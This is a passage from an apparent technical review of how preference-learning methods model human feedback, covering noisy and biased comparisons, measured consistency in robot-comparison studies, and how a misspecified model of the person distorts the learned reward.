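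Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, doubted that any single formula could describe human feedback. They wrote that the usual assumption that people pursue their goals with unbiased noise "is, of course, wrong", and argued that a model must be personal, contextual and dynamic.

They call an answer personal because it depends on who gives it. A conscientious person may evaluate a robot differently from a careless one, and an expert can reliably judge things that a novice can't. Giving each person a separate β would not capture all of this, because people may differ in what they notice and understand as well as in how often they slip. A novice who could never demonstrate a task may still judge it competently if the screen presents it well.

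How people judge a system's behaviour also depends on the setting. Their example is a doctor, who may check an AI system's output more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone. Similarly, a car passenger might accept an overtaking manoeuvre when alone but reject it with a child in the back. Basu and colleagues found that preferred driving styles change between tasks, which supports this, at least for preferences.

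Finally, people change during the session as they learn what the robot can do and get tired or bored. The 2017 update ignores the order of the answers, so it can't represent these changes.

The paper calls for research and lists 18 open questions, but it proposes no formula that could be tested against the logistic model. Its criticism of how researchers test their methods is fair. A benchmark called B-Pref simulates people who make mistakes, skip some comparisons, or give too much weight to the end of a clip. Lindner and El-Assady welcomed it as a step forward and reported that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about people are wrong. But B-Pref's designers did not base the simulated errors on human data or on psychologists' research into bias, so methods that handle those errors may still fail with real people.

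### When there is no settled preference to find

All the models so far assume that the person has one reward function, even if her answers reflect it poorly. She may instead have two standards, such as speed and safety, and no fixed way to weigh one against the other. Benavoli and colleagues proved that forcing her to choose makes her look irrational, and they worked out the pattern her answers would follow.

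Let Δ₁ be the amount by which clip A beats clip B on the first standard, and Δ₂ the amount on the second. Each time she has to answer, she gives the first standard a weight between 0 and 1 and the second standard the rest. The weight averages t but varies a little from one occasion to the next, with a typical variation of τ. The probability that she picks A is then approximately

Φ( (t · Δ₁ + (1 − t) · Δ₂) / (τ · |Δ₁ − Δ₂|) )

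where Φ is here the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The top of the fraction is an ordinary reward gap. The bottom is the amount of noise, and it depends on the pair.

Suppose a person's weight on speed varies normally with mean t = 0.5 and standard deviation τ = 0.1, and the rest of her weight goes to safety. If option A is better by 3 on speed and worse by 2 on safety, the average gap is 0.5, and she picks A whenever her weight on speed is above 0.4, which happens about 84% of the time. If A is instead better by 0.6 on speed and by 0.4 on safety, the average gap is still 0.5, but she always picks A because it is better on both. The logistic formula with β = 1 gives 62% for both pairs. No other value of β fits both, because the formula gives pairs with the same average gap the same probability.

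This would explain why trade-offs between speed and safety can feel harder than the reward gap suggests. A robot that learned mostly from trade-offs would underestimate how reliably the person answers other questions.

The argument is purely theoretical. Asking people the same question twice would show how often they reverse themselves, but a reversal could come from a change in the person's weights or an ordinary slip. Reversals would support this account only if they were concentrated in questions that involve trade-offs.

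Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the person say that she can't compare the options, and having the robot learn each standard separately. They expect such a robot to be less certain of what she wants and so to hand decisions back to her more often. Handing decisions back suits a household robot better than a car that is overtaking.

### What a richer model costs

Defenders of the logistic formula could accept most of these criticisms and still reject the replacements, arguing that a more realistic model has more unknowns to estimate from the same few answers. Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models mainly because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones will probably make it harder. They also say that earlier attempts to learn people's biases from data had mixed results.

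In some cases more answers wouldn't help. Suppose the robot allows for misperception by giving each feature an unknown factor c, so that a person sees c times the true difference φ. The reward gap she perceives is then a sum of terms w · c · φ, one for each feature, and the robot can learn only the products w · c from her answers. In the camera example the product for speed is zero, which could mean a weight of zero or a factor of zero, and no number of comparisons from the same camera can separate the two. Someone who knows that the camera hides speed could tell the robot, but moving the camera would be better.

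A replacement model can also be wrong. Bobu and colleagues ran 1,200 simulations in which people followed LESS and 1,200 in which they followed the Boltzmann model. The robot learned best when its model matched the people, so using LESS on Boltzmann-rational people made the results worse. The regret model could fail in the same way with people who judge a clip only by what it shows.

This reply is a good reason not to adopt a complicated model just because its account of human error is plausible. It is a weaker defence of the logistic formula, because more data doesn't correct a systematic mistake in a simple model, as the four million to one odds show. The reply is strongest when a designer has tested the simple model on people answering the actual questions and found no large pattern in the errors.

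### Changing the person instead of the model

If people don't answer as the model predicts, a researcher could also try to change how they answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to make people's answers in the delivery game follow a chosen target, either partial return or regret.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. Calculating these values requires knowing the true reward function, so the experiment only tests whether people can be influenced at all. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate the target quantity, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked for their preferences. They repeated this experiment using a different game for the final questions. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question,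 from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

| Change | Target | Did answers fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Taught the rule | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
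| Taught the rule | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Taught the rule, new game | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Taught the rule, new game | Regret | No difference | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

The researchers judged the last column from graphs, without a significance test. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had nine or ten. The tests compared individual answers, and ten people gave about 500 of them. One or two unusual people could therefore have had a large effect on a group's result.

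Learning to calculate regret and then switching to a new game seems to have tired people out. They reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than people who had learned to add up rewards. They may also have had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained to add up rewards fitted the partial return model.

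Wording can also have unintended effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place. They wanted people to consider how things turned out, including luck. The answers moved significantly closer to the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly closer to the intended model.

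Rewording a question takes so little effort that even a small benefit would justify it, but it may change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how a person uses her reward function to answer, not the function itself. This was bound to be true in their experiments, because they had told everyone what each coin, sheep and move was worth. A passenger has no such list, and if the robot asks her which clip has better immediate outcomes, she may stop considering the lorry that the car is about to get stuck behind, even though she cares about it. Her answers would then fit the 2017 formula better but describe her wishes less accurately.

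The experiment on teaching people to add up rewards shows that a closer fit between answers and model doesn't guarantee a better reward function. The trained group's answers matched the partial return model more closely than the untrained group's did, but the reward functions learned from the trained group led to worse driving. The researchers blamed the model, because even answers that follow partial return perfectly can leave the right reward function undetermined.

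Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also draw on the view that human feedback is a kind of survey, in which the wording and layout help shape the answer. They cite studies in which people changed their judgments because they knew a program would learn from them. On this view, a designer has no neutral question to ask, and even "Which path do you prefer?" is one of many influences on the answer.

They left robots to future research, but Merker and colleagues' instruction to concentrate on named features is a similar remedy, and the people who tested it were also assigned a goal. To find out whether such training distorts a person's own wishes, researchers would have to collect her answers with and without it, then have her ride in a car trained on each set of answers and say which she prefers.

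## How consistently people compare robot movements

The dispute over the answer model is partly a factual one about how consistently people answer. Researchers have measured this in four ways, each of which can miss a kind of error.

| Measurement | What researchers compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-agreement | One person's answers to the same pair at different times | A bias that is the same each time |
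| Absence of cycles | One person's answers to linked pairs, such as A and B, B and C, A and C | A bias that still puts the clips in order |
| Agreement between people | Different people's answers to the same pair | A bias they share |
| Agreement with an assigned reward | A person's answers and those that a known reward implies | Errors people make only about their own wishes |

### The same pair twice

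The most direct evidence on whether people give the same answer twice comes from *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 42 people compared videos of a robot arm picking up a can and placing it in a bin. Each person judged 105 different pairs, made from 30 trajectories, plus ten repeats. The first repeat came after 15 pairs, and another followed after every ten more. The program picked each repeat at random from the pairs the person had already judged.

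Half the participants used a plain interface, with two videos side by side and a progress bar. The other half used FARPLS, which added links to key moments such as collisions and charts of features that were unusual in one of the clips. It also began with pairs whose clips differed clearly. After each repeated pair, it displayed praise if the participant had given the same answer as before and suggested a rest if not.

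| Result | Plain interface | FARPLS | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the same answer | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Total time spent judging | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | 0.002 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |

With the plain interface, people changed their answer about one time in five. Lyu and colleagues suspected that these people were overconfident, because they were less consistent than the FARPLS group but not significantly less confident. This is weak evidence, because their confidence was half a point lower, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance with groups of 21.

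We can't tell which of the aids improved self-agreement. Some of the gain may have come from easier repeats instead. Early pairs could be repeated at every later draw, so on average about 3.5 of the ten repeats came from the first 15 pairs, and FARPLS had chosen its early pairs to be clearly different.

### What 79% would mean in the logistic model

Suppose that every pair is equally hard and that a person's two answers to the same pair are independent. If she picks her favoured clip with probability p, she gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.79 when p is about 0.88, which the 2017 formula gives for a reward gap of 2. It equals 0.89 when p is about 0.94, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.8.

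These figures are only illustrative, because real pairs differ in difficulty. Someone who always gives the same answer to 58% of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest would also agree with herself 79% of the time, and would pick her favoured clip an average of 79% of the time across all pairs. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give averages between 79% and 88%.

Memory would make people look more reliable than they are, since someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it. Ties would make people look less reliable than they are. Lyu and colleagues scored answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that people could call two clips equal. In the "About Equal" model of Bıyık and colleagues, with δ = 1, a person facing a gap of 2 gives the same answer twice only 59% of the time.

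Self-agreement also depends on how the questions are chosen. It would probably have been lower with volume removal, because in 2019 that method gave people several pairs of movements they couldn't tell apart.

The scores are weak evidence of how much individuals differ. If everyone using the plain interface had the same 79% chance of repeating an answer, their ten-repeat scores would still have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points from luck alone. The actual standard deviation was 15. In the FARPLS group it was 16, compared with about 10 from luck alone, so those people probably did differ. Even there, luck would account for about 40% of the variance in the scores, so a robot could estimate each person's β only roughly from ten repeats.

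### Steady errors leave no trace

A person can answer repeated comparisons consistently even if her answers don't match her wishes. For example, someone who always clicks on the left-hand clip will choose the same clip each time unless the program swaps their positions when it repeats a comparison.

A bias can even raise self-agreement. When the dawdler can see both speed and distance, she picks A on the φ = (2, 1) query 40% of the time, so she gives the same answer twice 52% of the time. When the camera hides speed, she picks A 69% of the time and her self-agreement rises to 57%, although A is the clip she likes less.

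Lyu and colleagues found that people often overlook features. They asked the 21 people who had used the plain interface which of 11 features they had noticed. Eighteen had neglected power usage and 14 had neglected contact force, neither of which shows in a video. But eight had neglected orientation and seven had neglected speed, which do show. Showing someone the same pair twice can't reveal this kind of omission, because a person who never considers orientation ignores it both times.

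In an earlier study, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had each judged 36 pairs. One had missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Another first thought it essential that the robot not knock the can over, but changed the priority given to collisions after seeing that the robot could still pick up a fallen can. Such a change is reasonable as people learn during a session, but it breaks the assumption of fixed weights.

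### Do people's choices form cycles?

The best-known evidence of cycles comes from a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Amos Tversky had people choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours and the better chance when comparing the two ends of the set. These choices form a cycle because people ignored small differences in the chance of winning, just as the driver ignores small differences in closeness.

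Later researchers disputed how common such cycles are. Tversky had selected eight of 18 people because they showed signs of the pattern, then shown them each pair 20 times. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the results with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation in only one of the eight. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most data of this kind, including their own new data, are compatible with people having a ranking that is consistent at every moment but varies from one moment to another.

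The 2017 model can fail to fit a person's choices even if she never holds a circular preference. Suppose a driver has three equally common moods. In one she ranks three clips A, B, C, in another B, C, A, and in the third C, A, B. Overall, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The model can't produce those rates with any fixed reward.

The nearest evidence for robots comes from *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (Wilde and colleagues, 2019). In this study, 31 people drew traffic rules for a mobile robot in a simulated industrial site, then chose between two routes up to 20 times. The screen showed how long each route took and which rules it broke. The program assumed every answer was free of error and kept only the weights that fitted all of them.

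For four of the 31 people, no set of weights fit all their answers. These people may have made a slip or changed their minds, or their preferences may not have been a weighted sum of the listed features. A set of answers can be free of cycles and still fit no weighted sum. The other 27 people may also have made mistakes that went undetected, because the program stopped asking about a journey once all the remaining weights gave the same route, so it could detect contradictions only between different journeys.

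*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), on assistive robots for people with paralysis, describes human preferences as frequently intransitive. Its example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle her. These preferences don't form a cycle, so the example doesn't show intransitivity. A weighted sum of speed and silence can't represent them, but the designer could fix that by adding a feature for being both fast and silent.

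Ordinary collections of robot comparisons may not be able to reveal cycles. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each judged 50 pairs per task, drawn from 100 clips, and could not declare a tie. If each clip appeared in only one pair, as seems likely from those numbers, no two of a person's answers shared a clip, so their answers could not form a cycle.

### Agreement between people

Two people can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they want different things. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), six people tried ways of walking in a powered exoskeleton. Some consistently preferred gaits with more dynamic stability, while others consistently preferred more static stability. A robot that treated their disagreement as noise would have learned a compromise that might have suited nobody. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark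 of people's preferences about robot actions, therefore estimates the quality of answers from each person's answers to repeated questions instead of from agreement between people.

*A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021) measures how well four people agreed with themselves and with each other when scoring the behaviour of robots moving near people. Each person scored 200 situations twice. On one question, their agreement with themselves was "almost perfect" on a standard scale. Their agreement with each other was mostly one step lower, and for one pair it was two steps lower. Both kinds of agreement were generally lower on a second question, possibly because people differ about how a robot should move to reach its goal efficiently. The participants scored single situations, so the results may not apply to comparisons.

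In *AlignDiff* (2023), three annotators watched the same 100 pairs of videos of a simulated walking robot. For each of five attributes, they said which video showed more of it or that the two were equivalent.

| Attribute | All three agreed | All three agreed, leaving out "equivalent" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% |
| Preference for left or right leg | 79% | 97% |
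| Humanness | 72% | 86% |

Much of the disagreement was about whether the clips differed enough to matter. The method of Sadigh and colleagues has no "equivalent" answer, so these annotators would have had to pick a clip, and many of their choices might have been little better than guesses.

Agreement was lowest for humanness, the most abstract of the five attributes and probably the closest to asking which clip is better. Even there, the 86% in the last column means that any two annotators agreed about 91% of the time, because when three people split over two options, one of the three pairs still agrees. But AlignDiff's annotators had detailed guidelines and judged one named attribute at a time. A driver who must weigh speed against safety has a harder task and more room to differ from other people.

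### Following a reward that someone else has set

Researchers can count mistakes if they tell people what to prefer. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) mainly tried to read preferences from electrical activity in the brain, but they also recorded button presses. They showed 11 people a target movement of a robot arm, then nine pairs of other movements to judge against it, and repeated this for 16 targets. A computer calculated which movement in each pair was geometrically closer to the target. People picked that movement 92% of the time.

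Most people did worse on the same two targets. The logistic model can explain this if the movements being compared were about equally close to the target. But the same pattern would appear if people consistently judged closeness by a different standard from the computer's. The 92% may also slightly understate their accuracy, because they pressed the button only to agree with a statement such as "Path 1 was better than path 2", and anyone who forgot to press it appeared to disagree.

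The crowdworkers who tested *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, had a task closer to the 2017 task. They judged clips of a simulated car turning left across traffic, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' answers. Agreement reached 98%, but only after workers had seen five worked examples and the researchers had discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. The figure therefore measures how well people can apply an expert's standard after training and screening. Ordinary passengers are not trained or screened this way, and they have no expert answer to match.

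In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people comparing clips of video games disagreed with the game's true reward 5–10% of the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so the assumption implies an error rate of at least 5%, which fits the Atari range fairly well. But the Atari figure can't confirm the assumption, because an average over all the pairs doesn't show whether people still make mistakes on the easiest ones.

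An average error rate also doesn't show whether people tend to err in the same direction. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot movements with each clip's true total reward shown above it. In some ambiguous pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The researchers had offered the totals only as a tiebreaker, so these choices weren't failures to follow instructions. But several people departed from the reward in the same direction, which wouldn't usually happen if their errors were independent. The same pattern appeared in the delivery game, where people favoured paths that ended in a better position.

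### Tiredness and presentation

Most of these figures are averages over a whole session, but people's reliability may change during it. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees called the task "incredibly tedious" after only 36 pairs. In the main study, people spent less and less time on each pair. Lyu and colleagues took this as a sign of growing familiarity, but people who had stopped paying attention would also speed up. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), participants took a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking to limit the effect of fatigue on their choices, but this doesn't tell us how large the effect would have been without the breaks.

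What people see on the screen can also affect their comparisons. In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023), people judged the paths of robots moving through crowds in four settings. When they rated each path separately and could see collisions between the robot and pedestrians, one method of tuning the robot was among the favourites in every setting. When they ranked all the paths from a video that didn't show the collisions, that method was no longer among the favourites in two of the settings. The change from ratings to rankings could explain part of this, but the result is what we would expect if people judge only what they can see. People might still have answered consistently if they had been shown either version twice.

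Some methods of collecting answers remove contradictions before anyone can count them. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), participants rated settings of a powered exoskeleton and also compared them directly. If someone chose the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two matched. This may well catch slips, and it gives the learning program more consistent data. But it also makes undecided participants settle on an answer, and the final data don't distinguish them from participants who were certain.

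## How far a wrong model of the person distorts the learned reward

No simple model of how people answer can match real people exactly. A designer therefore needs to know whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct reward weights.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about how a wrong model of the person affects the learned reward. Both concern learning from demonstrations, where the robot watches a person act and picks the reward that makes her actions most likely under its model. The researchers measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the right probabilities and grows as its probabilities get further from the right ones. If a person picks A 55% of the time and the model predicts 45%, the divergence is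 0.02.

### A tiny bias in the worst place

In the researchers' example of the pessimistic result, a person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1. The reward depends on one unknown number, θ. She wants the left end if θ is near 0 and the right end if θ is near 1. The robot sees her pick a single point at the far right and concludes that θ is near 1.

But suppose people who want the left end overrate one extremely narrow strip at the far right, which makes them a billion times more likely to choose a point there than their reward would suggest. If the strip is a trillionth of the line wide, they still land in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the robot's model describes almost everything they do. Yet a choice inside the strip is hundreds of millions of times more likely to come from someone who wants the left end than from someone who wants the right. The robot doesn't know that they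 overrate the strip, so it infers θ almost exactly backwards from such a choice.

The general theorem covers any set of observed actions from a continuous range, and any limit on the model's error, however small. Within that limit, there is always a possible person for whom the observed actions were the most likely, but whose true weights are so far from the inferred weights that the squared distance is more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues thought such a person unlikely to exist, because her behavior would have to depart from the model at exactly the actions the robot happened to see.

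### When the damage stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem limits the average damage:

squared distance between inferred and true weights ≤ (2 / c) · average model error

The average covers the situations the person actually encounters. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best-fitting ones. When c is large, wrong weights fit badly, so a small error in the model can't move the estimate far.

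The theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards everywhere as the weights change, for both the person and the robot's model. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less likely as some reward rises can't become more likely again as that reward rises further. Some simple problems break this condition. In one 3-by-3 grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

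One step of the published proof confuses the actions the person really takes with those she would take if the inferred weights were her own. With plenty of data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

- The inferred weights fit her behaviour at least as well as her true weights do, because the robot chose them for their fit.
- Their advantage can't exceed the model's error at her true weights, because no probabilities fit her behaviour better than the real ones.
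- Weights at a given distance from the best-fitting ones must fit worse by at least c/2 times the squared distance, so the distance can't be large if the advantage is small.

This argument puts a condition only on the shape of the robot's model. A designer can check that condition, but nobody could check a similar one on how a person actually chooses.

In the experiments, the error in the learned reward grew at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, which agreed with the bound. In three simulated grids, people could head for a valuable goal past patches of lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable square. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others undervalued later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the robot inferred the position of a landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly.

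Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights, then gave the robot a series of models that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot. The error in the learned reward shrank as the imitation's share grew. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to learn, and each model in the series was closer than the last to how the people flew. A researcher who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be sure that it brings the model closer to the truth.

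### Applying the theorems to comparisons

In a comparison, the question corresponds to the situation and the answer to the action. The logistic formula has the shape the bound requires, provided the robot asks varied questions. With only one question, c is zero, because the answer gives no information about the part of the weights perpendicular to φ.

The person with the dawdler's weights, (−0.6, 0.8), can't see speed because the camera travels with the car. If the robot alternates between the φ = (2, 1) and φ = (1, −2) queries, she picks A 69% and 17% of the time, whereas her weights imply 40% and 10%. The average model error is about 0.10 and c is at least 0.22, so the bound allows the learned weights to be up to 0.94 from the true ones. The robot actually settles on (0, 0.8), which is 0.6 away. Two sets of weights in the unit ball can be at most 2 apart, so this error is serious but limited.

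The pessimistic theorem doesn't carry over directly, because a choice between two answers can't contain a narrow strip. But c depends on the questions, and it becomes very small when the clips are nearly identical. On the φ = (0.12, −0.16) query, the dawdler should pick A 45% of the time and the tailgater 55%. Suppose a dawdler has a slight habit of clicking on the left, where the program always puts A, and so picks A 55% of the time. The model's error is only 0.02, but she answers exactly like the tailgater, whose weights are the opposite of hers. If the clips were more alike, an even smaller habit would have the same effect.

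Volume removal, scored with the logistic formula, ranks these near-identical pairs highest, while information gain avoids them. On the φ = (1, −2) query, a shift of ten percentage points would raise the dawdler's chance of picking A from 10% to 20%, still far below the tailgater's 90%.

The optimistic theorem is therefore the better guide for a robot that asks clear and varied questions. But the average error in the bound is taken over the questions the robot chose. If the robot favours questions that the person answers oddly, the bound gets looser, even if the model describes her answers to most other questions well.

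### The short-sighted walker

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan separated the harm done by a person's bias from the harm done by the robot not knowing about it. They simulated people with different biases and gave the robot either the correct model of the bias or the standard noisily rational model.

When the robot had the correct model of the person, biased people were often more informative than perfectly rational ones. In a driving task, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the robot had to work out which of four reward functions the driver had, which takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was, so watching provided almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if the reward function gave speed enough weight, and merged otherwise,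 which provided about one bit. In small random environments, every type of bias but one could be more informative than perfect rationality, given enough data and the right degree of bias.

This benefit probably matters less for comparisons. The far-sighted driver was uninformative because all far-sighted drivers acted alike in that situation, and a robot that designs its own questions can choose a different one. Each answer also provides at most one bit of information, and a person who never errs already provides the full bit when the robot considers both answers equally likely.

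The results were much worse without the correct model of the person. In one grid, a walker could reach a smaller reward nearby or a larger one further away. The walker looked at most four steps ahead, so it didn't consider the larger reward and went to the smaller one. A robot that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearer reward was worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

Across the random environments and the driving task, this kind of mistake harmed learning far more than the biases themselves did. The robot could even end up with a worse belief than it started with. Part of the harm came from the robot's confidence, however. It assumed a β of 10, and the researchers scored it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, which heavily penalizes confident errors. A lower β would presumably have reduced the harm.

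That result does carry over to comparisons. In the camera example, a hundred answers from the dawdler moved the robot's estimate from even odds to about four million to one in favour of the tailgater. On the same logarithmic score, where lower is better, the robot went from 0.69 to about 15, so it would have done better to ask her nothing.

Chan and colleagues also found that the robot's model of the person didn't have to be exact. A robot that modeled the right type of bias but got its strength wrong often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The same was true of a robot that modeled a short-sighted person as gradually discounting later rewards when she actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

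### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

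They simulated people demonstrating paths through grids with patches of lava and varied how the robot's list of possible demonstrations differed from the person's. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. "Best path" means the best one on either list.

| Robot's list | Was the best path open to the person? | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
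| Missing some of her options | Yes | 0.04 | not stated |
| Includes options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 | not stated |
| Both mistakes | Yes | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Includes options she didn't have | No | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Both mistakes | No | 2.06 | 24.7 |

A negative loss means that the mistaken robot happened to do better. Exchanging the two lists turns every loss into an equal gain, so the first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the losses and gains from such mistakes cancel out on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either list and each exchange is equally likely.

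The last row contains the worst errors. In one case the person could choose only between two long paths through lava, and she picked the slightly better one. The robot's list of her options contained that path and others that were all shorter and had less lava. Because she seemed to have chosen the worst path available, the robot inferred that she liked long walks and lava. This can happen only when the robot's list both includes better options that she didn't have and omits worse ones that she did. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short.

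In a comparison, the list of options is the two clips on the screen, so the robot can hardly be mistaken about what the person could choose. But the extreme case can still occur, because with only two options, anyone who doesn't choose the better clip chooses the worst one available. Every wrong answer therefore pushes the robot's belief about the reward away from the truth.

### Can the robot learn the bias too?

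A robot might try to avoid the distortion caused by a wrong model of the bias by learning the bias and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never determine which combination of bias and reward is correct, even if the robot could observe what a person would do in every situation.

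A person can be described as a reward function plus a planner, which turns her wishes into actions. Many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. She might want nothing and just happen to act this way, she might want only to do exactly what she does, or she might want the opposite of what she appears to want and have a planner that always works against her wishes.

In the formula for comparisons, β multiplies w · φ, so changing the sign of both β and w leaves every probability the same. Someone who likes tailgating and usually picks the clip she prefers therefore gives each answer with the same probability as someone who likes dawdling and usually picks the clip she likes less. The 2017 method rules out the second person only because it assumes that β is positive.

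The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour contains enough information to generate that behaviour, and turning the behaviour into one of the absurd explanations takes only a few more lines of code. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few more lines, so a preference for simplicity can't rule these explanations out.

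The researchers also argued that a sensible explanation would be much longer, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. This argument is a conjecture, supported by examples such as an irrelevant number distorting what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which the relevant operations can be written briefly.

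A robot can still learn a person's wishes, but someone has to supply an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake. One such assumption, which few would object to, is that people usually choose what they prefer. It rules out a person who prefers slowness but perversely chooses speed, but not a person whose camera view hides speed.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a robot could learn using assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, the robot also knew the person's reward in some of the tasks, and in the other it assumed that she was close to rational. They trained a neural network planner to reproduce the behaviour of simulated people in grids with seven rewarded squares.

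The table compares the version with some known rewards to two robots that assumed a fixed model of the person. It shows the percentage of the best possible reward that each obtained, averaged over five biases.

| Simulated people | Exact planner, assumes no errors | Neural network, assumes noisy rationality | Neural network, learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, without random errors | 95% | 75% | 87% |
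| Biased, with random errors | 56% | 84% | 93% |

When both robots used a neural network, the one that learned people's biases did better than the one that assumed noisy rationality. But when people made no random errors, an exact planner that ignored their biases did better than both. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. When people were perfectly rational, the exact planner obtained 98% of the possible reward, and the network that learned how they planned obtained 87%.

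When people also made random errors, the exact planner did much worse because it did not allow for mistakes. In these grids, ignoring random errors was far more harmful than ignoring bias. But the task may have made bias look unusually harmless. The researchers suspected that a robot could do well just by identifying the best square, which most of the biased people still reached eventually. For a driver, the learned weights must also reflect the right trade-offs.

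The assumption of near-rationality was essential in the version without known rewards. When the researchers didn't initialise the network as a rational planner, the robot obtained either about 3% of the possible reward or a negative reward, depending on how they trained it. The method also used 8,000 examples of each simulated person's behaviour. A passenger who answers ten questions provides far less data, so a robot would have to learn most of the bias from other people and assume that the passenger shared it.

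### People who are still learning

A bias is even harder to identify if it changes. When a person is still finding out which actions are rewarding, what an observer can infer from them depends on how they learn (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, May 2026).

If the observer can assume only that a person's average shortfall from the best action eventually disappears, the observer can learn which action is best for her but not how good the others are. If she always takes the same action, she might find the alternatives worthless or just as good, and the observer could never tell which by watching her.

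If she instead keeps making noisily rational choices, based on estimates that get closer to the truth, the observer can recover the whole reward by counting how often she takes each action and working backwards through the formula. With two options, the estimated gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, divided by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks towards zero if her own estimates improve fast enough and she keeps trying every action.

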